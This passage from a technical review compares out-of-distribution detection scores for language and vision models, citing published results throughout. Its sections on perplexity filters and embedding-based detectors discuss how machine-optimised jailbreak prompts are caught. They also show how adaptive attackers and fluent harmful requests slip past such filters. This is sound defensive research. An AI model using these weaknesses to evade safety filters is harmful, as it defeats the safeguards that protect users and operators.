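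Experiments show the same tendency in real models. Pasten and colleagues asked several language models to continue a sequence of 190 zeros, then changed one randomly chosen digit other than the last. In 100 attempts per model, the change never altered the next token. Veličković and colleagues used a small Transformer and Google's Gemma 3 4B to compare a string of zeros with one that ended in a 1. As the strings got longer, their perplexities moved closer together, while the probability of copying the final 1 fell sharply. The results for Gemma were noisy, partly because the model sometimes predicted an early end to its answer.

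The theorem establishes that a model's confidence on one long input can lead to errors on very similar inputs, and that perplexity can fail to reveal those errors. It guarantees that such strings exist at sufficiently large lengths, but gives no practical estimate of how long they have to be. It also doesn't show that a detector would overlook an unfamiliar input, because it concerns the perplexity of an answer, not of the input.

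### Averaging hides short anomalies

The last step of that proof, dividing the cost of an error by the length of the text, also weakens detectors that score inputs. Suppose that a prompt has 180 ordinary tokens at 3 bits each and 20 tokens of gibberish at 12 bits each. The average is

$$\frac{180 \times 3 + 20 \times 12}{200} = 3.9 \text{ bits}$$

This is a perplexity of about 15, compared with 8 for the ordinary part alone, and many harmless texts also have a perplexity of 15. A window that covers only the 20 strange tokens has a perplexity of $2^{12} = 4{,}096$. In a 1,000-token prompt, the same gibberish would raise the overall perplexity to only about 9, but the window's perplexity would still be 4,096.

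Veličković and colleagues discuss a related argument by Fang and colleagues, who blame averaging for the poor match between perplexity and performance on long texts and propose computing perplexity on far fewer tokens. When the location of an anomaly is unknown, the simplest version of this idea is to divide the text into short windows, compute the perplexity of each, and use the highest as the score.

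The position and length of the windows affect the result. If 20-token windows don't overlap, the gibberish can be split evenly between two windows. Each window then averages 7.5 bits, so its perplexity is about 181 instead of 4,096. Ten-token windows avoid this problem because any 20-token passage contains at least one complete window.

But shorter windows have noisier averages, as short texts do. A long text also contains more windows, and any of them can trigger a false alarm. If each ordinary window has a 0.5% chance of exceeding the threshold, a prompt with 20 such windows has an almost 10% chance of triggering a false alarm. The threshold therefore has to be higher for windows than for whole texts.

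*Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* looks for suspicious tokens individually. A single improbable token is weak evidence, since an unusual surname can be as hard to predict as gibberish. A method like this therefore also needs information about the surrounding tokens.

### Perplexity filters for prompts

Some developers have used perplexity to detect prompts that a computer has optimised to get around a language model's safety training. These prompts often contain long strings of gibberish, which makes them easier to detect this way.

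Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a plain filter, which scores the whole prompt, and a windowed one, which scores ten tokens at a time. They set the plain filter's threshold to the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in ordinary language, and the windowed filter's threshold to the highest perplexity of any window in that collection. This method requires no examples of gibberish, but it makes the result depend on the most unusual prompt in the collection.

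Across five language models, the plain filter caught at least 99% of the machine-optimised prompts and the windowed filter caught practically all of them. When Jain and colleagues simulated adversaries who knew about the filter, the plain filter missed nearly all the prompts in some tests, while the windowed filter still caught about 80%.

To measure false alarms, they ran both filters on ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chatbots. These are the shares that each filter wrongly flagged:

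| Model that computes the perplexity | Plain filter | Windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon-Instruct | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT-Chat | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

The rates vary widely even though all five models scored the same instructions. One likely reason for the false alarms is that ordinary instructions vary more than the requests in AdvBench, so some exceed a threshold based on those requests.

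Alon and Kamfonas used GPT-2 to compare the perplexity of about 1,400 machine-optimised prompts and about 175,000 ordinary ones. Nearly 90% of the machine-optimised prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times as high as those. These ordinary prompts were mostly single words or short phrases, especially if they contained code, mathematics, misspellings or words from other languages. One-word replies such as "yes" and "continue" had no valid perplexity, probably because there was no earlier token to predict them from.

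Since most of these harmless prompts were short and the machine-optimised ones were long, Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. They measured performance with the F2 score, which combines precision and detection rate, with more weight on detection. On prompts without human-written attacks, a perplexity threshold of 400 scored 0.870, a threshold of 1,000 scored 0.916, and the classifier scored 0.991. However, they trained the classifier on examples of the gibberish it was supposed to detect, and because it uses length, it may not work as well on shorter anomalies.

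### What the false alarms mean in practice

How useful a filter is depends on how rare its targets are. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, and 100 of them contain machine-optimised gibberish. If a windowed filter catches all 100 and wrongly flags 8.9% of the rest, it produces about 89,000 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 900 is correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be 0.01%.

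Jain and colleagues consider rejecting so many harmless prompts untenable. They suggest that a filter could instead select prompts for further checks or help identify malicious users. In the example above, a second check that keeps all 100 real cases and only 1% of the false alarms would leave about 990 prompts, of which about one in ten is a real case. This assumes that the second check doesn't make the same mistakes as the first, which is more plausible if it doesn't rely on perplexity.

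Harmful prompts in ordinary language pass a perplexity filter because they are not unlikely text, and neither a better threshold nor a shorter window helps. Alon and Kamfonas's classifier caught 355 of the 359 machine-optimised prompts in the test set but none of the 23 human-written ones, which had perplexities similar to those of normal text. Jain and colleagues set their thresholds so that every request in AdvBench would pass. The failure to catch fluent harmful requests is one reason to base detectors of unsafe prompts on embeddings instead.

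## How does sequence likelihood compare with scores from a model's internal representations?

A network may represent a harmful request differently from an ordinary one even when both are fluent enough to pass a perplexity filter. This representation, called an embedding, is a vector of activations inside the network. To embed a text, researchers often average one layer's token vectors into a single vector $z$. An OOD score can then measure how far $z$ lies from the embeddings of the training data.

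### Distances and energy

The Mahalanobis distance, which Denouden and colleagues applied to an autoencoder's codes, works the same way on embeddings, with $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ as the mean and covariance matrix of the training embeddings. OOD detectors usually leave it squared, which doesn't change the ranking:

$$\mathrm{MD}(z) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)$$

The covariance matters because embeddings vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose an embedding has two independent values with mean 0 and variances of 100 and 1. The point (10, 0) has a distance of 1, while (0, 5) has a distance of 25 even though its Euclidean distance to the mean is smaller. If the training data have class labels, detectors usually compute the distance to each class mean and keep the smallest.

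The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from $z$ to the $k$-th closest training embedding $z_{(k)}$, usually after scaling all embeddings to length 1:

$$S_{\text{NN}}(z) = \|z - z_{(k)}\|$$

Unlike the distance from a single mean, nearest-neighbor distance suits training data that form several groups, but the detector has to store and search a large set of training embeddings.

The energy score uses the logits instead of the embedding:

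$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = -\ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}$$

Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between logits, whereas energy also depends on their overall size. Logits of 10 and 0 give the same confidence as logits of 2 and −8, but the energies are about −10 and −2, so the second input looks less familiar. For a language model, the classes are the vocabulary's tokens, and the score is the average energy over the output.

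### Mahalanobis distance is a density score

If a Gaussian describes the training embeddings, the negative log-likelihood of an embedding with $d$ values is

$$-\ln p(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{MD}(z) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln|\Sigma| + \tfrac{d}{2}\ln 2\pi$$

Only the first term depends on $z$, so a threshold on the Mahalanobis distance applies Bishop's rule to embeddings. The nearest-neighbour score is also a rough density estimate, since neighbours are closer together where the density is high. Both scores therefore differ from perplexity mainly in what the density describes. Perplexity covers every token, while an embedding keeps the features that were useful in the network's training, which may include the topic but leave out much of the wording.

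The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance under a second Gaussian, fitted to a broad background collection:

$$\mathrm{RMD}(z) = \mathrm{MD}(z) - \mathrm{MD}_0(z) = 2\ln\frac{p_0(z)}{p(z)} + \text{constant}$$

The relative Mahalanobis distance is a likelihood ratio, like the ones that correct likelihoods on raw inputs. Suppose embeddings have two values, both with mean 0 in the training data and the background data. The first has variance 1 in both datasets, and the second has variance 1 in the training data and 25 in the background data. A familiar text at (4, 0) has a Mahalanobis distance of 16 from the training data, and an unfamiliar one at (0, 3.5) has a distance of 12.25, so the familiar text is wrongly ranked as more unusual. Subtracting their background distances, 16 and 0.49, gives relative distances of 0 and 11.76, which correctly rank the unfamiliar text as more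 unusual.

### Summaries of unfamiliar articles

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) compared these scores on PEGASUS, a summarization model they fine-tuned on BBC articles with short summaries. They fitted one Gaussian to 10,000 BBC examples and the background Gaussian to 10,000 examples from C4, a large collection of web pages. They did this separately for the embeddings of the articles and those of the summaries.

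The OOD inputs were articles from other publishers, personal stories from Reddit, and two kinds of conversation. All scores in this table except the one in the last row use the model's output:

| Score | CNN/DailyMail | Newsroom (38 publications) | Reddit stories | Forum discussions | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
| Energy | 0.460 | 0.592 | 0.960 | 0.899 | 0.981 |
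| Nearest neighbour | 0.860 | 0.791 | 0.948 | 0.926 | 0.968 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, input | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |

Perplexity ranked CNN/DailyMail articles as slightly more normal than BBC ones. Averaging it over ten summaries, each generated with random parts of the network switched off, took ten times the computation and raised the AUROC only to 0.497. The plain Mahalanobis distance reached 0.944 without background data, so those data do not explain the advantage of embeddings. Ren and colleagues used a value of $k$ recommended for other data, so their nearest-neighbour result may understate how well that method can perform.

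The experiment measures the perplexity of the summary given the article, so it provides little evidence about scoring the articles themselves with a language model.

Output embeddings did better than input embeddings on the other publishers' articles, possibly because poor summaries look very different from the reference summaries. For some CNN articles, the model's whole summary was "All images are copyrighted."

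Ren and colleagues also trained a logistic regression classifier to distinguish BBC embeddings from background embeddings. This method is closely related to the relative distance: if both Gaussians had the same covariance, the quadratic terms in the distance would cancel and leave a linear function of $z$, as in logistic regression. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.989 for CNN/DailyMail summaries, but it gave news from other publishers similar scores to chat dialogues. The relative distance placed that news between BBC articles and chat dialogues, which is more useful when a model can still handle mildly unfamiliar inputs.

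The distance can also help locate an anomaly. Ren and colleagues removed one sentence at a time and measured how much the score fell. In an article with tweets pasted into it, the tweets raised the score and the main text lowered it.

### Translation, and the law texts that every score missed

The second model translated English into French. Ren and colleagues trained it on data from WMT, an annual translation competition, and used web text for the background. For translation, embeddings of the input generally worked better than those of the output:

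| OOD text | Perplexity of output | Mahalanobis, input | Relative Mahalanobis, input |
|---|---|---|---|
| News from 2014 | 0.570 | 0.534 | 0.798 |
| Medical | 0.363 | 0.704 | 0.840 |
| Computing | 0.343 | 0.828 | 0.959 |
| Film subtitles | 0.359 | 0.900 | 0.969 |
| Koran | 0.657 | 0.737 | 0.957 |
| Reddit comments | 0.633 | 0.668 | 0.943 |
| Law | 0.392 | 0.511 | 0.389 |

The background model makes a large difference here, perhaps because single sentences contain less evidence than whole articles. Replacing the web text with sentences from C4 gave similar results on most datasets.

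No score detected the law texts as out-of-distribution. The highest AUROC for them was 0.511, and two programs designed to judge translation quality reached only 0.435 and 0.459. The law texts shared more of their vocabulary with the training data than any other test set did. In a sample, 48.8% of their distinct words also occurred in the training data, compared with 45.4% for held-out text from the training source. The model also translated the law texts best, with an average quality score of 0.781, compared with 0.674 for the held-out text. The scores failed to recognise that the law texts came from a different source, but rejecting these texts would have discarded the best translations.

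### Perplexity still helps to decide which outputs to keep

The same problem arises with the news summaries. Human raters gave summaries of BBC articles an average of 0.698 out of 1, compared with 0.624 for CNN/DailyMail articles and 0.376 for chat dialogues. Rejecting every CNN/DailyMail article would therefore lose many usable summaries. Ren and colleagues propose selective generation, in which the system withholds an output only if its predicted quality is poor.

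They measured how well each score predicts quality with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and 0 if they disagree as often as they agree. Perplexity and distance turned out to be useful in different places:

| Score | BBC only | Chat dialogues only | Four datasets combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, output | 0.053 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
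| Both, by percentile rank | 0.250 | 0.237 | 0.415 |

For articles similar to the training data, perplexity helps identify poor summaries, while distance, which is computed from the model's internal representations, hardly helps. For chat dialogues, perplexity's correlation with the quality ratings is indistinguishable from zero, though each dataset has only 100 rated summaries. Ren and colleagues suggest that perplexity reflects ambiguity in the task, while distance reflects a lack of training data. Their combined score adds the two percentile ranks, so a summary at the 30th percentile for perplexity and the 90th for distance scores 120.

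In translation, perplexity worked better than the distance until the system withheld about 65% of its outputs, after which the distance worked better. Combining the two raised $\tau$ to 0.361, from 0.286 for perplexity alone.

### Larger pretrained encoders

In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) tested researchers' long-held assumption that good detection needs class labels or fine-tuning. They kept pretrained networks unchanged and fitted two detectors to unlabelled in-distribution embeddings. One is the Mahalanobis distance from a single overall mean. The other, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the embeddings and applies SCOPED's ratio of steepness to curvature.

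The image encoders were three sizes of DINOv3, and the language models three sizes of Qwen3. The text tests used the assistant requests in CLINC150 and the film-review sentences in SST. These are the AUROCs for the smallest and largest versions:

| Familiar data | OOD data | Mahalanobis, small → large | ReSCOPED, small → large |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.864 → 0.970 | 0.864 → 0.969 |
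| 200 ImageNet classes | Two near-OOD sets, average | 0.707 → 0.887 | 0.614 → 0.882 |
| CLINC150 | Requests outside its scope | 0.856 → 0.903 | 0.856 → 0.900 |
| SST | Other text collections | 0.939 → 0.951 | 0.764 → 0.949 |

With the largest encoders, the simple distance did about as well as the more elaborate detector, which suggests that the encoder matters more than the choice between these two scores. Larger encoders also did well on a pair of datasets that diffusion models had separated poorly. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, ReSCOPED on the largest DINOv3 detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.943, whereas the best diffusion score on pixels had reached 0.657. But the two results differ in training data as well as in score, because DINOv3 learned from far more images than CIFAR-100 contains.

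Larger models did not always do better. On SST, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.965 with BERT, a much older and smaller language model, which was higher than with any of the Qwen3 models. For house numbers against CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.983 with larger DINOv3 models.

CLINC150 also allows a rough comparison with sequence likelihood. A fine-tuned Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters scored 0.821 with its likelihood and 0.917 with the ratio of that likelihood to the original model's. The Mahalanobis distance on an unmodified Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters scored 0.903. Embeddings therefore did clearly better than plain likelihood on this dataset but not better than the ratio, although the models differ and the test procedures may too. Embeddings take less extra computation when the system already runs the model. Barkley and colleagues report that ReSCOPED adds 5.4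 milliseconds, and it can reject a prompt before the model starts to answer.

### Unsafe prompts as unfamiliar prompts

*Trust The Typical* applies nearest-neighbour scores to safety. Ganguly and colleagues collected about 40,000 harmless instructions and embedded each one with three sentence encoders. For each encoder, they describe a new prompt by four measures, all based on balls that reach from a point to its $k$-th nearest neighbour:

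- Precision records whether the prompt falls inside the ball around any harmless instruction.
- Density counts how many of those balls contain it, scaled by the size of the collection.
- Recall is the share of harmless instructions inside the ball around the prompt.
- Coverage records whether that ball contains at least one of them.

This gives 12 numbers per prompt. The detector fits these numbers with either a mixture of Gaussians or a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the harmless examples. The detector needs no harmful examples. But the ball around a new prompt reaches to its neighbours among the other prompts under test, so a prompt's score can depend on what else is in the batch.

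On AdvBench, whose requests all passed Jain and colleagues' perplexity filters, the two versions had AUROCs of 0.968 and 0.958. On six collections of toxic comments and hate speech, the support vector version had AUROCs between 0.963 and 0.994. When set to catch 95% of the offensive posts in OffensEval, one of these collections, it wrongly flagged 2% of harmless prompts, while the specialised safety models and commercial services flagged at least 52%. On Civil Comments, however, it flagged 17% of harmless prompts, and Google's Perspective API flagged 14%.

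The results were much weaker on two other collections, BeaverTails (AUROCs of 0.728 and 0.608) and XSTest (0.679 and 0.580). DuoGuard, a specialised safety model, reached 0.853 and 0.842.

The test design may explain some of this contrast. For each benchmark, the harmless prompts came from the instruction collections, not from the benchmark. A detector could score well on hate speech partly by distinguishing social media posts from instructions. The AUROC stayed close to 0.98 across 14 languages on a benchmark of toxic text, but the harmless examples came only from English collections, so a detector that flagged any text that wasn't in English would also score well. Harmless prompts in those languages would make the test better.

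Detection failed when Ganguly and colleagues took both kinds of text from one source. They used pairs of chatbot responses and treated the one people preferred in each pair as safe. Every method they tried had an AUROC of about 0.5. They attribute this to the data, because the preferred responses also contained a lot of toxic language. The detector did recognise harmful requests disguised as study questions, with an AUROC of 0.98.

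A relative Mahalanobis distance on one encoder reached only 0.556 to 0.653 on the toxic collections, far below its results for summaries. But in a separate illustration with 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, the plain Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.733 for the ordinary distance. Subtracting a background can evidently remove useful evidence as well as noise.

### Sparse codes from several layers

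Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) looked beyond the final layer in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activations from a code in which only a limited number of values are active. For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, each code had 2,048 values, and the autoencoder set all but the largest 128 or 384 to zero. The method, SAID, ignores the reconstruction error and uses the codes. If $z_l$ is the code at layer $l$ and $\mu_{\hat c,l}$ is the average code there for the class that the classifier predicts, the score, with its sign reversed so that higher means more likely to be OOD, is

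$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l \in L} \frac{z_l \cdot \mu_{\hat c,l}}{\|z_l\|\,\|\mu_{\hat c,l}\|}$$

Karmacharya and colleagues tested it on eight datasets with new classes or subjects, from near-OOD photographs to handwritten digits and chest scans. These are the AUROCs for two classifiers, with SSB-hard as an example of a difficult near-OOD set:

| Score | Transformer, average | Transformer, SSB-hard | ResNet-50, average | ResNet-50, SSB-hard |
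|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAID | 0.924 | 0.726 | 0.896 | 0.643 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.894 | 0.713 | 0.740 | 0.469 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.890 | 0.726 | 0.856 | 0.711 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.874 | 0.649 | 0.872 | 0.564 |
| Energy | 0.708 | 0.588 | 0.871 | 0.721 |

SAID's higher averages come mostly from images that are very different from the training data. On SSB-hard, it ties with the relative Mahalanobis distance when the classifier is the transformer, and does worse than the energy score when the classifier is ResNet-50. The ranking of methods can also depend a lot on the classifier, as the energy score's results show.

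Karmacharya and colleagues found that textures and artificially corrupted photographs stood out most clearly in earlier layers, while NINCO, a set of near-OOD photographs, stood out most in the final layer. Blur and noise don't help a classifier choose a label, so its later layers may discard them, and a score that uses only the last layer can miss them. The study tested only images, and the method requires a separate autoencoder for each layer.

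### Do these scores answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues extend their criticism of classifier confidence to distances between embeddings. These distances measure whether an input's features are unusual, but an input from a different distribution can have ordinary features. The researchers trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Because training had not required the classifier to distinguish dogs from cats, their features overlapped almost completely, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537.

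To estimate how much error would remain even with the best possible score, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and OOD images. Even this "oracle" could not fully separate ImageNet from difficult OOD sets. With features from DINOv2's largest model, which was pretrained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was still more than 5 points below perfect. This is an estimate rather than a strict limit, because a nonlinear score might do somewhat better.

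Features that vary without helping detection also cause some of the error. When Li and colleagues used the OOD images to choose the most useful directions, the Mahalanobis distance improved by more than 10 points on average. But directions chosen for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so we can't choose the right directions without knowing what OOD data to expect.

Confidence scores separated familiar photographs of several objects from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. In a language test, a classifier trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another was 96% accurate on familiar examples. A threshold that accepted 95% of these examples also accepted more than 95% of examples from one OOD dataset and more than 92% from another.

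The usual remedies have similar limits. Training a classifier to be uncertain about a set of outliers improved detection on most benchmarks but lowered its accuracy by more than 10% on photographs whose style or quality had changed. Adding an "unknown" class worked only for inputs similar to the examples used to train that class. Methods that measure uncertainty about the model's parameters became less useful as the training data grew, because more data reduced that uncertainty without making the unfamiliar inputs any more familiar.

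Li and colleagues argue that a detector should estimate the probability that an input is OOD, which depends on the ratio $p(x \mid \text{OOD})/p(x)$. The relative Mahalanobis distance has this form, with the background Gaussian representing the OOD data. They object that it doesn't solve the problem because it uses only in-distribution data. This objection applies to the version for classifiers, whose background Gaussian is fitted to all the training classes together. The version for summaries and translations fits the background to outside text, so it includes an assumption about what unfamiliar inputs look like and works only as well as that assumption holds.

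*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) accepts the criticism but adds that some apparent failures come from faulty benchmarks. One benchmark's OOD set included a class from the training data, and correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper also reports a large gap between an oracle and detectors that have no OOD examples.

Barkley and colleagues' results address this indirectly. Their encoders learned without the labels of the familiar classes, so training did not push them to keep only the features that separate those classes. This makes the cat-and-dog failure less likely, though their largest encoder still averaged only 0.887 on the near-OOD sets for ImageNet.

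Scores from internal representations look less promising on harder tests. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) takes its OOD images from ImageNet's validation set. The best supervised setup used a DINOv3 model with 7 billion parameters and a variant of the relative Mahalanobis distance. When it accepted 95% of the familiar images, it also accepted 64.4% of the OOD ones. Mahalanobis scores did best on six of the eight models, but their lead over other scores was small.

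### Which score suits which shift?

The evidence comes from different models and datasets, so this table is a guide to what to try first. The figures are AUROCs unless stated otherwise.

| Shift or task | Score to try first | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in a new style or domain | Perplexity of the input | 0.987 for business reviews after film-review sentences | Flags text that a classifier may handle well |
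| Requests on new topics | Mahalanobis distance on a large language model, or a likelihood ratio | 0.903 and 0.917 on CLINC150 | The ratio needs a fine-tuned model |
| Unfamiliar documents given to a summarizer | Relative Mahalanobis distance on outputs | 0.958 for other news, 0.998 for chat | Needs background data and a generated summary |
| Machine-optimised gibberish in a prompt | Perplexity in short windows | Caught practically all of it | False alarms on about 9% of ordinary instructions |
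| Harmful requests in fluent language | Nearest-neighbour measures fitted to safe prompts | 0.968 on AdvBench | 0.58 to 0.73 on XSTest and BeaverTails |
| Photographs of new classes | Mahalanobis distance on a large pretrained encoder | 0.970 for CIFAR-100 after CIFAR-10 | Most OOD images pass in the hardest tests |
| Blur, noise and unusual textures | Features from earlier layers | Clearer separation than in the final layer | The best layer varies with the shift |
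| Poor outputs for familiar inputs | Perplexity of the output | $\tau$ of 0.256 with human ratings | Loses its value on unfamiliar inputs |
| Poor outputs for mixed inputs | Output perplexity combined with relative Mahalanobis distance | $\tau$ of 0.415 with human ratings | Tested on only 400 rated summaries |
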